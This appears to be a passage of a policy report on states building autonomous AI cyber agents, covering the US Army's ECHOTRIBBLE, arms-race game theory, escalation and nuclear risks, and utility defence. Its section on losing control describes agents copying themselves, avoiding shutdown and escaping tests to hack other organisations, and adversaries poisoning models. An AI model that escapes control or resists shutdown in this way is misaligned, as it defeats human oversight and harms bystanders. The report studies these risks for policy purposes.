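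The US Army's cyber command is buying a more ambitious system, ECHOTRIBBLE, which would move through computer networks by itself, finding and "neutralizing" targets. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, quotes a public requirement that the system operate "with minimal human oversight", including on networks with no outside connection. Companies submitted 65 proposals, and the Army heard five and chose one in early October, without naming the winner. It planned to have a prototype by about 23 November, which was optimistic because the project still had no contract in October.

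For *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, the journalist Sam Biddle (2026) obtained documents that the Army had circulated to possible contractors. Stanciuc recounts that in one of them the Army told bidders that offensive missions were the main focus, and that neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or completely.

Dubber and Lazar predicted something much like this, but they also expected states to design such agents to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies. Army Cyber Command's offensive work is against military targets, and nothing reported so far about ECHOTRIBBLE suggests that the Army wants to use it to threaten civilians.

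It is also unclear how much freedom the Army will give its agents. The command's plan in the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* leads only to "semi-autonomous" agents by 2033. TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions* reported in August 2026 that human commanders still decide which risks a machine may handle. Those accounts may describe projects other than ECHOTRIBBLE, or the Army may want a capability that it does not yet intend to use freely.

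Other governments have published less. Britain's National Cyber Force, which carries out the country's offensive operations, promised in 2023 to keep them accountable, precise and calibrated. That promise would be hard to keep with an AI agent that chooses its own methods. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, but that statement was about military AI in general. Russia, Iran and Israel publish little about their offensive plans, so most of what analysts believe about them comes from what their hackers have done.

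### Spying, theft and war

Espionage is the motive with the best evidence, since Chinese state-linked groups have already used AI agents for it. The HACCA researchers, writing in Just Security, give the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management as an example of what a more capable agent could do alone. Chinese intelligence spent months inside government networks and copied the security-clearance files of millions of employees and contractors. Defenders may notice that much data leaving a network, so the researchers expect spies to leave small AI models inside hacked networks to read the files and send back only the most valuable ones.

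A state that builds AI agents for spying also gets much of what it would need for sabotage, so it could end up with a weapon against infrastructure without having decided to build one.

North Korea has an unusual reason to want such agents, which is to steal money. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion in 2025, roughly $1.5 billion of it in a single theft from the exchange Bybit. Agents could try many exchanges at once, and one success could pay for many failures. Theft also avoids most of the problems that make coercion difficult, because a thief does not have to convince anyone of anything. North Korea has not announced plans for autonomous agents, so analysts are inferring this motive from its record and its need for cash.

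Support for military strikes is the reason American officials give most openly. Otto (2026), in *Pentagon cyber chief*, reports a speech by Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian official for cyber policy, who said demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply". She wants to deny enemies their data "as we go into a kinetic fight", meaning one with physical weapons. The White House boasts of two operations in which American hackers contributed to brute force. It says they supported the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites and left Venezuela's defenders "blind and uncomprehending" during the capture of Maduro.

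AI could help meet that demand. In testimony to Congress in April, Sutton (2026) called it "imperative" to adopt the most advanced AI quickly. Just Security cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion. The hackers had used up the attacks they had prepared and could not replace them fast enough. AI agents that prepared new attacks during a war would relieve this shortage, and they might also let a state attack without months of preparation.

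### Leverage and harassment

Dubber and Lazar stress the appeal of these systems to smaller powers without nuclear weapons. This makes sense in theory, but there is little evidence for it. They cite one academic article for their claim that states already believe in cyber deterrence. Most of the countries known for serious offensive hacking already have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, North Korea and, by most accounts, Israel.

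Iran is the main exception. It had a long record of cyberattacks on foreign companies, including Saudi Aramco, but this did not deter the United States from bombing its nuclear sites in June 2025. Nobody thought that Iran could black out the American grid for a week, so the bombing is weak evidence about how well a much stronger cyber weapon would deter an attack. Iran could reasonably conclude either that cyber weapons do not protect it or that it needs better ones.

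Harassment is a more modest aim, and states already pursue it. If France is right that Iran attacked its supermarkets' refrigerators, Iran caused fires and food losses with very little skill and without making a demand. AI agents would let a state do this more often and in more places. Stronger countries want limited options too. According to Otto, Sutton described cyber operations as an option leaders can use "below the level of armed conflict" before they turn to physical force.

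Many governments hide their role by working through contractors or criminals, who may have aims of their own. Members of APT41, a state-linked Chinese hacking group, also attacked video game companies for personal profit. Dubber and Lazar warn governments against giving autonomous agents to such people, who may lack the discipline to control them. They add that anyone who obtained an agent's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, could rebuild the rest of the agent.

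The American government may also involve private companies, though openly. In its strategy, the White House promises companies incentives to "identify and disrupt adversary networks". The Congressional Research Service compares this to the old debate over "hacking back", in which Congress has never settled who would approve targets or what legal protection companies would have.

### Fear of falling behind

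Cyber Command justified its AI request partly by pointing to China. In budget documents quoted by Breaking Defense, officials wrote that adversaries, especially China, are investing heavily in AI to "hold U.S. critical infrastructure at risk". Agencies routinely warn about rivals when they ask for money, so the warning does not prove that officials are afraid. But such a fear would be rational even for a government that did not want to coerce anyone.

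A simple game shows why. Two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to build autonomous agents. Building costs *c*. A state that builds gains coercive value *v*, and its rival loses the same amount. With the invented figures *v* = 5 and *c* = 2, the results are as follows, with A's result first:

| | B builds | B does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −2, −2 | 3, −5 |
| **A does not build** | −5, 3 | 0, 0 |

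If B does not build, A gets 3 by building and 0 by holding back. If B does build, A gets −2 by building and −5 by holding back. Building therefore leaves A better off by 3 (*v* − *c*) whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both build and end up worse off than if neither had, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

Each state builds if it believes that the value of coercion, *v*, is greater than the cost of building, *c*. AI can therefore start a race by lowering *c*, even if coercion is worth very little. If *v* is 1, for example, neither state builds at a cost of 2, but both build if AI cuts the cost to 0.5.

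A government might think an agent worth building even if it were almost sure that coercion would fail. The HACCA researchers think an early agent would cost tens of millions of dollars to develop. In the compliance model, the original threat could win a concession worth up to $2 billion. A 5% chance of winning that much is worth $100 million on average, before any allowance for retaliation.

The game understates the harm a cheap race can do, because it leaves out accidents and each state loses only what it spent. Suppose that *v* is still 1 and *c* is still 0.5, but each state's agents accidentally do an average of 0.4 in damage to their owner and 3 to the other state. Each state still gains 0.1 by building, whatever the other does, but when both build, each ends up at −3.9. The damage that a state's agents may do to its rival does not affect its decision, however large that damage is.

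The game also leaves out how long a lead lasts. If *v* is worth 5 a year but the rival can catch up in three months, being first brings in only 1.25, which does not cover a cost of 2. A state that expected its rival to hold back would then do better to hold back too. The HACCA researchers suggest that the United States and China might decline to build fully autonomous agents for this reason, or because early versions may be too unreliable. But a state that expects its rival to build anyway still has to build, so the outcome depends heavily on how each state judges the other's intentions.

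The game also omits any chance for states to choose again or agree on limits. It treats coercion as the only benefit, whereas North Korea would want stolen money whatever its rivals built. Persuading governments that cyber coercion fails would remove one motive for building these systems but leave several others.

### When defence looks like an attack

Ben Buchanan's 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* explains why intentions are hard to read in cyberspace. A government that wants warning of foreign attacks has a good reason to break into foreign hackers' computers and see what they are preparing. It may also gain access to other important networks in advance, in case of war. A victim who finds the intruder cannot easily tell whether it came to spy or to do damage, and the intruder could change its purpose later, so it is safest for the victim to assume the worst. The victim may then break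 into the first government's networks to protect itself, which looks just as threatening to that government.

Reconnaissance, defence and attack involve similar work. Around 2009, Cyber Command's planners estimated that the first 90% of the work was the same for all three, because each requires finding a target and getting a hold on it. Borghard and Lonergan quote Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, on this estimate.

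American policy closely fits Buchanan's description. The White House wants to defeat hackers "before they breach our networks and systems", which seems to require entering networks abroad. A Chinese official who found an American agent in one of those networks would have only Washington's assurance that it was there for defence.

AI agents may make such discoveries more alarming. Stuxnet's code was written for particular equipment at Natanz, so investigators could work out its purpose. A general-purpose agent can copy files one day and delete them the next if its instructions change. Those instructions may be in plain language, though. CrowdStrike learned a good deal about Vapor Panda's aims by reading what its agents had done, and a victim who captured an agent might learn that it had orders only to watch, but nobody could be sure the orders would stay the same.

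### Retaliation and escalation

Fear of retaliation mostly restrains the use of these agents. The White House writes that it will not confine its responses to "the 'cyber' realm", so a state that attacked American infrastructure could face sanctions or bombs. That threat does much less to stop a government from building the agents, since the government can do so in secret and without hurting anybody.

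In practice governments have rarely gone that far. Borghard and Lonergan wrote their 2019 article partly in answer to American intelligence and military leaders, who had warned Congress that cyber weapons could encourage states to strike first and escalate quickly. They give four reasons why this had not happened:

1. A state that wants to retaliate by computer may have no way into a suitable target at that moment. Paul Nakasone, then the head of Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its tools rarely lasted six months.
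2. The damage is usually limited. Hurricane Sandy left more than 8.5 million Americans without power in 2012, some of them for weeks, and the long outages caused about 50 deaths. Borghard and Lonergan expect a cyberattack on the same scale to kill a similar number, which is few by the standards of war.
3. An attack uses up secret tools and may cost the attacker access that it was using to spy.
4. Few governments will use physical force over an attack that has killed nobody. The article mentions two that did, the United States against Islamic State in 2015 and Israel against Hamas hackers in 2019. Neither target was a state that could hit back hard.

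They allow for an important exception. If the stakes are high and a government is determined to escalate, it may use missiles if it lacks cyber options. They also accept that one government may treat an attack as an outrage while another considers it minor.

All of this evidence concerns human hackers, and AI could weaken most of the argument. AI agents might find a way into a suitable target sooner and do more damage there. They might also make footholds so easy to replace that using one up hardly matters. The fourth reason depends on the second, because people are more likely to demand a military response to an attack that kills. Borghard and Lonergan also think the need to rebuild lost access creates pauses in a crisis when tempers can cool and diplomats can talk. Agents that regained access within hours would shorten those pauses.

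Public opinion may still discourage military retaliation for cyberattacks. In a 2019 experiment, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to various imaginary attacks. People were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for an attack by other means, even when the effects were comparable. Survey answers are a weak guide to how people would react during a real blackout, and presidents do not always follow the polls. If the finding holds, though, cyberattacks are less likely to escalate but also harder to deter, because a state that expects a mild response has less reason not to attack.

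Attackers also have to consider damage to their allies and themselves. NotPetya spread to Russian companies, and Chinese exporters would suffer if American ports or banks stopped working. An autonomous agent adds to this risk because it chooses its own route. It might go through a hospital or a company in an allied country to reach a military network if that was the easiest way in, and its owner might find out only afterwards.

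### Accidents with nuclear systems

The worst unintended target would be the network a country uses to control its nuclear weapons. In Just Security, the HACCA researchers argue that hacking has seldom led to serious escalation partly because human operators could pause or call off an operation. AI agents would make attacks on military systems more frequent, and they fail in ways that people understand less well. If an agent strayed into a nuclear command system, or merely seemed to be heading for one, the victim might think its ability to retaliate was in danger and might have to decide how to respond before anyone could explain what had happened.

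In a 2023 experiment on how leaders might react, Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer had 580 people play the leaders of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis. Some groups had a cyber weapon that worked against the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable.

Knowing about a weakness in their own nuclear system gave players no immediate reason to launch, despite the obvious worry that leaders who fear losing their nuclear weapons will use them first. The researchers were more concerned about players who had the cyber weapon, because confidence in it encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. To a lesser extent, the researchers also worried that players with a vulnerable system would let junior commanders or machines decide on a launch, which makes an accident more likely.

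The players' lives were not at risk in the game, and real leaders might be more cautious or more frightened. The game also did not include autonomous agents. But the finding about confidence is worrying because the best AI models now succeed every time on some simulated networks. A general who had seen those results might trust an agent to attack a nuclear command system even though nobody had tested it on one.

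### Losing control of an agent

A government could also lose control of its own agent. This risk is the only restraint that ought to apply before any attack, because the loss of control could happen during a test. Dubber and Lazar argue that it makes cyber agents more dangerous than armed robots. A robot that escapes its operators soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so it does about as much harm as an industrial accident. But software can copy itself, and an agent that had spread across many countries would survive the loss of any one machine. Its owner could never be certain of having found every copy.

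Dubber and Lazar concede that a large model divided among distant computers would run slowly and that its parts would be hard to keep coordinated. They regard these as engineering problems that a well-funded state might solve within a few years. They also argue that heavy network traffic would not necessarily expose the agent, because thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without anyone noticing in time. The HACCA researchers consider the danger serious but unlikely with early agents, which would have to obtain computing power, avoid shutdown and keep pursuing a goal of their own at the same time.

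The US Army already wants some of the relevant abilities. Stanciuc describes a slide in which the ECHOTRIBBLE software starts on one laptop, looks for other connected devices and produces versions of itself for Apple and Windows machines. Copying a small program across one network on command falls far short of escaping onto the internet, but a system designed to spread with little supervision and resist an enemy's defences would already have some of the abilities it needs to escape.

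According to DefenseScoop, the Army asked companies for ideas about defensive agents after several AI developers had disclosed that their own agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. The Army knows about this problem, and one of its officials referred in public to the attack on Hugging Face. Its principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, nevertheless spoke of agents that might one day respond to hackers "even autonomously". David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that ordering such systems to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous".

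An enemy could cause the loss of control on purpose. Sutton told Congress that AI models are vulnerable at every point in their supply chain, starting with their training data. A rival that tampered with a model, or broke into the channel its owner uses to send orders, could turn the agent against the country that built it. This risk gives a careful government a selfish reason to go slowly. How much it slows a government down depends on whether officials expect the damage to fall on their own country or another.

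### States with less to lose

These restraints work best on rich countries at peace. China and the United States trade with each other, would each lose a great deal in a war, and have nuclear forces that an accident could bring into a conflict. A weak state at peace also has good reason to fear retaliation, because a stronger country could respond with something far worse than a cyberattack.

Desperation reduces a state's restraint more than weakness does. A government that expects an invasion or a coup may have little left for an enemy to threaten. If enemy aircraft are already bombing it, it has less reason to worry that a cyberattack will start a war. Borghard and Lonergan also expect their own reassuring argument to fail in this situation.

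Isolation also reduces a state's fear of spillover. North Korea has few computers on the global internet and little legal trade, so a global worm would hurt it less than almost any other state. It is already under heavy sanctions, and its nuclear weapons make an invasion unlikely. Of the states that might release a poorly controlled agent, North Korea probably has the least reason to worry about where the agent spreads.

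Weaker states have more reason than others to worry about losing control of an AI agent, because they have fewer specialists to test it or to track it down if they lose control. But they may worry less. A government that downloads a free model and adapts it in a hurry may not know enough to see the danger, and one fighting to survive may accept it.

The main limit on these states is what they can build. Open-weight models help them much more with breaking into office networks than with damaging a power station. A desperate government with an agent built on such a model would therefore find it easiest to cause widespread, poorly aimed damage, which would also be the hardest kind to stop in return for a concession.

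## How defence and recovery reduce the value of the threat

A country facing cyber coercion can reduce every term in the compliance model. If it separates its networks and finds intruders, an attack is less likely to work (a lower s). If its engineers can run equipment by hand and have spare parts, the same attack does less damage (a lower D). And if it can identify attackers and would plausibly retaliate, a coercer is less likely to go ahead with the attack (a lower w).

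The effects of these improvements multiply. In the original example, the threat could win a concession worth up to $2 billion. Halving s, D or w alone would cut that to $1 billion, assuming the chance of an attack after compliance (q) falls in proportion to s and w. Halving all three would cut it to $250 million.

Defence also largely avoids the secrecy problem that attackers face, because a spare transformer works just as well after a rival has seen it. A government that trusts its preparations can refuse a demand even if nobody else knows about them. But a coercer who doesn't know about them may attack anyway, so the government has good reason to publicise its preparations.

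### Keeping services running

Dubber and Lazar want operators to divide infrastructure networks into segments and strictly control the traffic between them, so that an AI agent in a water treatment plant cannot reach the power grid. They also propose more experimental defences, such as decoy systems that lure an agent into copying itself to a place where researchers can study it. They acknowledge that segmentation is old advice, and say many operators have not followed it because of cost, complexity and misplaced confidence in existing safeguards.

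They also want operators to keep ways to work without computers, including manual controls and paper copies of vital records. Some American plants switched to manual controls during the 2026 water attacks, and officials reported no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

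Manual control is harder on a large network. A town can send someone to open a valve, but a regional grid with hundreds of substations might need hundreds of trained people at once. There may also be fewer such people in future. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming essential to running American infrastructure and will gradually replace workers, leaving fewer opportunities for humans to step in. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems they still struggle with. A utility that replaces its operators with AI may increase D even if attackers don't become more capable.

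### Four ways to discourage an attack

The political scientist Joseph Nye described four mechanisms that can keep states from doing harm through cyberspace: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. Denial lowers s and D, and the other three lower w. Some scholars would count only punishment and denial as deterrence, but Nye thinks the label matters less than the effect.

Punishment means retaliation, which can range from a diplomatic protest to military force. Retaliation depends on attribution, though Nye thinks imperfect attribution is often enough, because an attacker can't be sure how well it has hidden. Convincing the public is harder. After the Sony attack, American officials at first held back their evidence against North Korea, and many technical experts doubted their claim. A press leak about American access to North Korean networks won over some doubters but exposed a valuable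 source.

AI could make attribution harder by removing familiar clues, such as reused code and hackers' working hours. It can also leave new clues, such as the transcripts CrowdStrike recovered from Vapor Panda's agents.

Denial makes an attack look futile. Nye suggests that Japan might have judged the attack on Pearl Harbor differently if it had understood how well the United States could recover. Some preparations are expensive, such as stockpiling generators and transformers, but others are cheap, such as teaching sailors to navigate by the stars in case satellite navigation fails. Nye expects the best military and intelligence hackers to get through most defences. But basic precautions stop weaker attackers, like those behind the French refrigeration attacks, so governments can concentrate on the more capable ones.

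Entanglement means that an attack would also hurt the attacker, for example by damaging a trading partner. In 2009, Chinese military officers urged their government to sell some of its dollars to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out how much this would cost China, and the government agreed with the bank. A blackout of the American grid would also hurt China's economy. Entanglement can restrain an attacker even if the victim has poor defences and never identifies who attacked, but it does little to restrain North Korea. It can also fail when one side starts to cut economic ties. Trade with the United States did not stop Japan from attacking in 1941, partly because an American embargo had made Japan's leaders fear that their country would be strangled if they did nothing.

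Norms work through reputation. A state that breaks a widely shared rule may lose influence abroad, even if nobody retaliates. Like punishment, this depends on other countries knowing who was responsible.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

The offence-defence balance compares what an attacker must invest to succeed with what a defender must invest to stop it. In September 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged that AI had so far helped defenders more, by letting them do more work and respond to attacks as they happened. But CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) gives three reasons why this might change:

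1. The most powerful AI needs a lot of computing. Defenders may not be able to afford to use it everywhere, whereas an attacker can concentrate on one weak place.
2. AI that ran whole attacks by itself would make them faster and more useful in a war, and leave people less chance to de-escalate.
3. AI makes mistakes, and a reckless attacker can tolerate them better than a power company can.

The first reason looks weaker at current prices than it did before. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If a test attack on each one cost $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on a simulated network, testing them all would cost $8.4 million. Working plants would need more careful testing than a simulation, and fixing what the tests found would probably cost more than the tests themselves.

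Lohn (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that there is a single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn collects nine common arguments that cyberspace favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and expects AI to strengthen some and weaken others. For example, an attacker needs only one success, but may have to get through several layers of defence. AI can help the attacker find a way in and help the defender watch each layer.

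Some of the advantages Lohn lists for attackers matter less for coercion. Attackers can usually choose whom to strike and when, but a coercer needs a target whose loss would hurt a government, and has to keep its access until the deadline it sets has passed.

*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (National Academies, 2026) forecasts that AI will favour attackers at first, because it can readily speed up finding flaws and writing exploits. Defenders' work is harder to speed up because they have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and change systems that other people depend on. In the longer run, the report says, AI could let defenders search for flaws, repair them and watch for intruders continuously. That would favour defenders, because they can see far more of their own networks than an attacker can. Paul England, one of the report's experts, calls the long-term outlook "cautiously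 optimistic" in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026).

AI already finds and repairs some flaws before attackers can use them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes how Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that human reviewers had missed. SQLite's developers repaired it before the flawed code appeared in an official release. Google and Meta have also used language models to write repairs. Anthropic has since given selected companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Verizon, access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic says the model can find thousands of flaws across major operating systems, including some that went undetected for years.

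There is a mathematical reason to expect this to help defenders eventually. Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders independently find the same share of them. Attackers can use the flaws that they have found and the defenders have not fixed:

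| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if customers install every fix | Usable flaws if customers install 30% of fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 43 |
| 90% | 9 | 66 |

In the middle column, the number of flaws that attackers find and defenders have missed rises at first with more searching, then falls as defenders fix nearly everything. In the last column, the number only rises. An organisation that seldom installs fixes becomes less safe as AI gets better at finding flaws, even if AI helps both sides equally. The figures are invented, and real programs also gain new flaws as their makers change them.

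### Why small utilities and hospitals lag

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge" for organisations that depend on old software, employ few security staff and install updates late. A British government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. The WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals in 2017 by exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

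AI that writes fixes faster does little for these organisations. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, says software makers already fix about 97% of the zero-days it reports before its deadline, normally 90 days. The longer delay often comes after the fix is ready, and AI makes that delay more dangerous. One of the paper's two authors used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now a very old model, to turn published descriptions of several serious flaws into working attacks within hours.

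This neglect used to be fairly rational, because skilled hackers were scarce and had better targets than a small organisation with little money. AI agents remove that reason by making it cheap to attack everybody. Organisations also have less reason to pay for prevention when much of the harm from an attack falls on their customers. Murphy and Stone's examples are mostly companies that lost data or money, but a state looking for badly protected infrastructure benefits from the same neglect.

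*Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) reports that rural water systems have severe funding shortages, ageing equipment and usually no security experts on staff. Flaws in industrial equipment are also slow to fix for reasons outside a utility's control. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in software used in many products. The fix was simple, but a plant with affected controllers had to wait for the manufacturer to rebuild and test the controllers' software. This took weeks, and never happened where the manufacturer had gone out of business. Installing an update may also mean stopping the process that the equipment controls, which a water company will be reluctant to do over a flaw that nobody has yet used against it.

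### Help for utilities in 2026

In August 2026 the National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer hackers, launched the Water Watch Center. It pays security companies to monitor small utilities' networks, at no charge to the utilities. Any water utility serving fewer than 10,000 people can apply, which covers more than 90% of community water systems. By late November the center was helping utilities in 26 states, and more than 100 systems had contacted it (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*).

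The volunteers had already learned how hard it is to help the country's water and wastewater utilities, which number about 150,000. Over two years, they recruited nearly 450 experts and paired many of them with utilities in seven states, according to HSToday's *Water Watch Center Launched to Defend Utilities Against Foreign Hacks*.

In October, Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute announced a $10 million programme of free tools and training for up to 500 water, electricity and gas utilities, an average of $20,000 each if every place is filled. About 97% of American utilities are small enough to qualify, according to *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026). Even if all 500 places went to small water systems that had not contacted the Water Watch Center, the two programmes together would reach little more than 1%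 of the water systems eligible for the centre's help.

Federal help is also limited. *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a six-month pilot, Project Watershed 250, in which 13 companies provide free services to Texas utilities. Officials may extend it to other states. The US Environmental Protection Agency has announced $11.75 million for ten projects to protect drinking water from hackers and extreme weather, but only at midsize and large systems. Greig reports that federal efforts to improve utilities' security have stagnated, leaving states to write their own rules.

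A country trying to resist coercion does not have to protect every utility equally. The Water Watch Center is looking for rural utilities in Maryland that serve military and intelligence sites. An enemy that wanted to delay American forces might attack those utilities first.

### Agreements not to attack infrastructure

In July 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed that states should not intentionally damage other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime. G20 leaders endorsed its report. The rule is voluntary and has a poor record. In December 2015 Russian hackers blacked out part of Ukraine, and the NotPetya attack followed in 2017. Russia was already in conflict with Ukraine, but Poland and France were at peace when hackers attacked Polish heat and power plants in 2025 and French refrigerators in 2026.

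The rule also has a large gap, because it does not clearly forbid gaining access to infrastructure networks or threatening to damage them. Volt Typhoon, for example, entered American infrastructure networks without damaging them.

Nye nevertheless thinks such rules can help. Norms often take decades to develop. In the 1950s, American military leaders twice advised President Eisenhower to use nuclear weapons in Asia, and the strong taboo against using them developed only later. The UN rule also avoids the worst verification problem because it protects certain targets instead of banning certain weapons. A harmless program and a weapon may differ by a single line of code, and a state that deleted its weapons could quickly write them again. Outsiders can see that a city has lost power without inspecting any code, though they still have to find out who was responsible. A victim that can show this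 can cite an agreed rule when it asks its allies for sanctions.

Dubber and Lazar argue against relying on a ban. They say that a ban would be hard to verify and that code spreads in a way nuclear material does not. After a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the US National Security Agency's hacking tools, criminals and other governments quickly used them. Dubber and Lazar also argue that a ban would least affect the states and criminals most willing to take risks, and that it might lead governments to spend less on defence. They offer no evidence for this last effect, and a government could sign a ban and still pay for defences such as spare transformers.

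Their argument is strong against a ban on building autonomous cyber agents but weaker against a rule on what states may attack. Such a rule can give states another reason not to attack, even if no one can prove what they have built. The National Academies' experts likewise expect limits on access to advanced models and chips to provide extra time at best, and think long-term security will depend more on resilience.

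The United States and China discussed AI several times in 2026 but announced no limit on attacks by AI agents. Their first talks on AI guardrails that year ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, officials held what Roytburg calls the two countries' first AI dialogue, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The two presidents then agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). According to China's account of the meeting, the two countries can work together to prevent the misuse of AI (quoted in Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, 2026, *Trump,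 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

A channel for discussing AI safety would do little to stop deliberate coercion, but it could help after an accident. If an American AI agent strayed into a Chinese power company's network, Washington could use the channel to warn Beijing, if it was willing to admit that it had built the agent.
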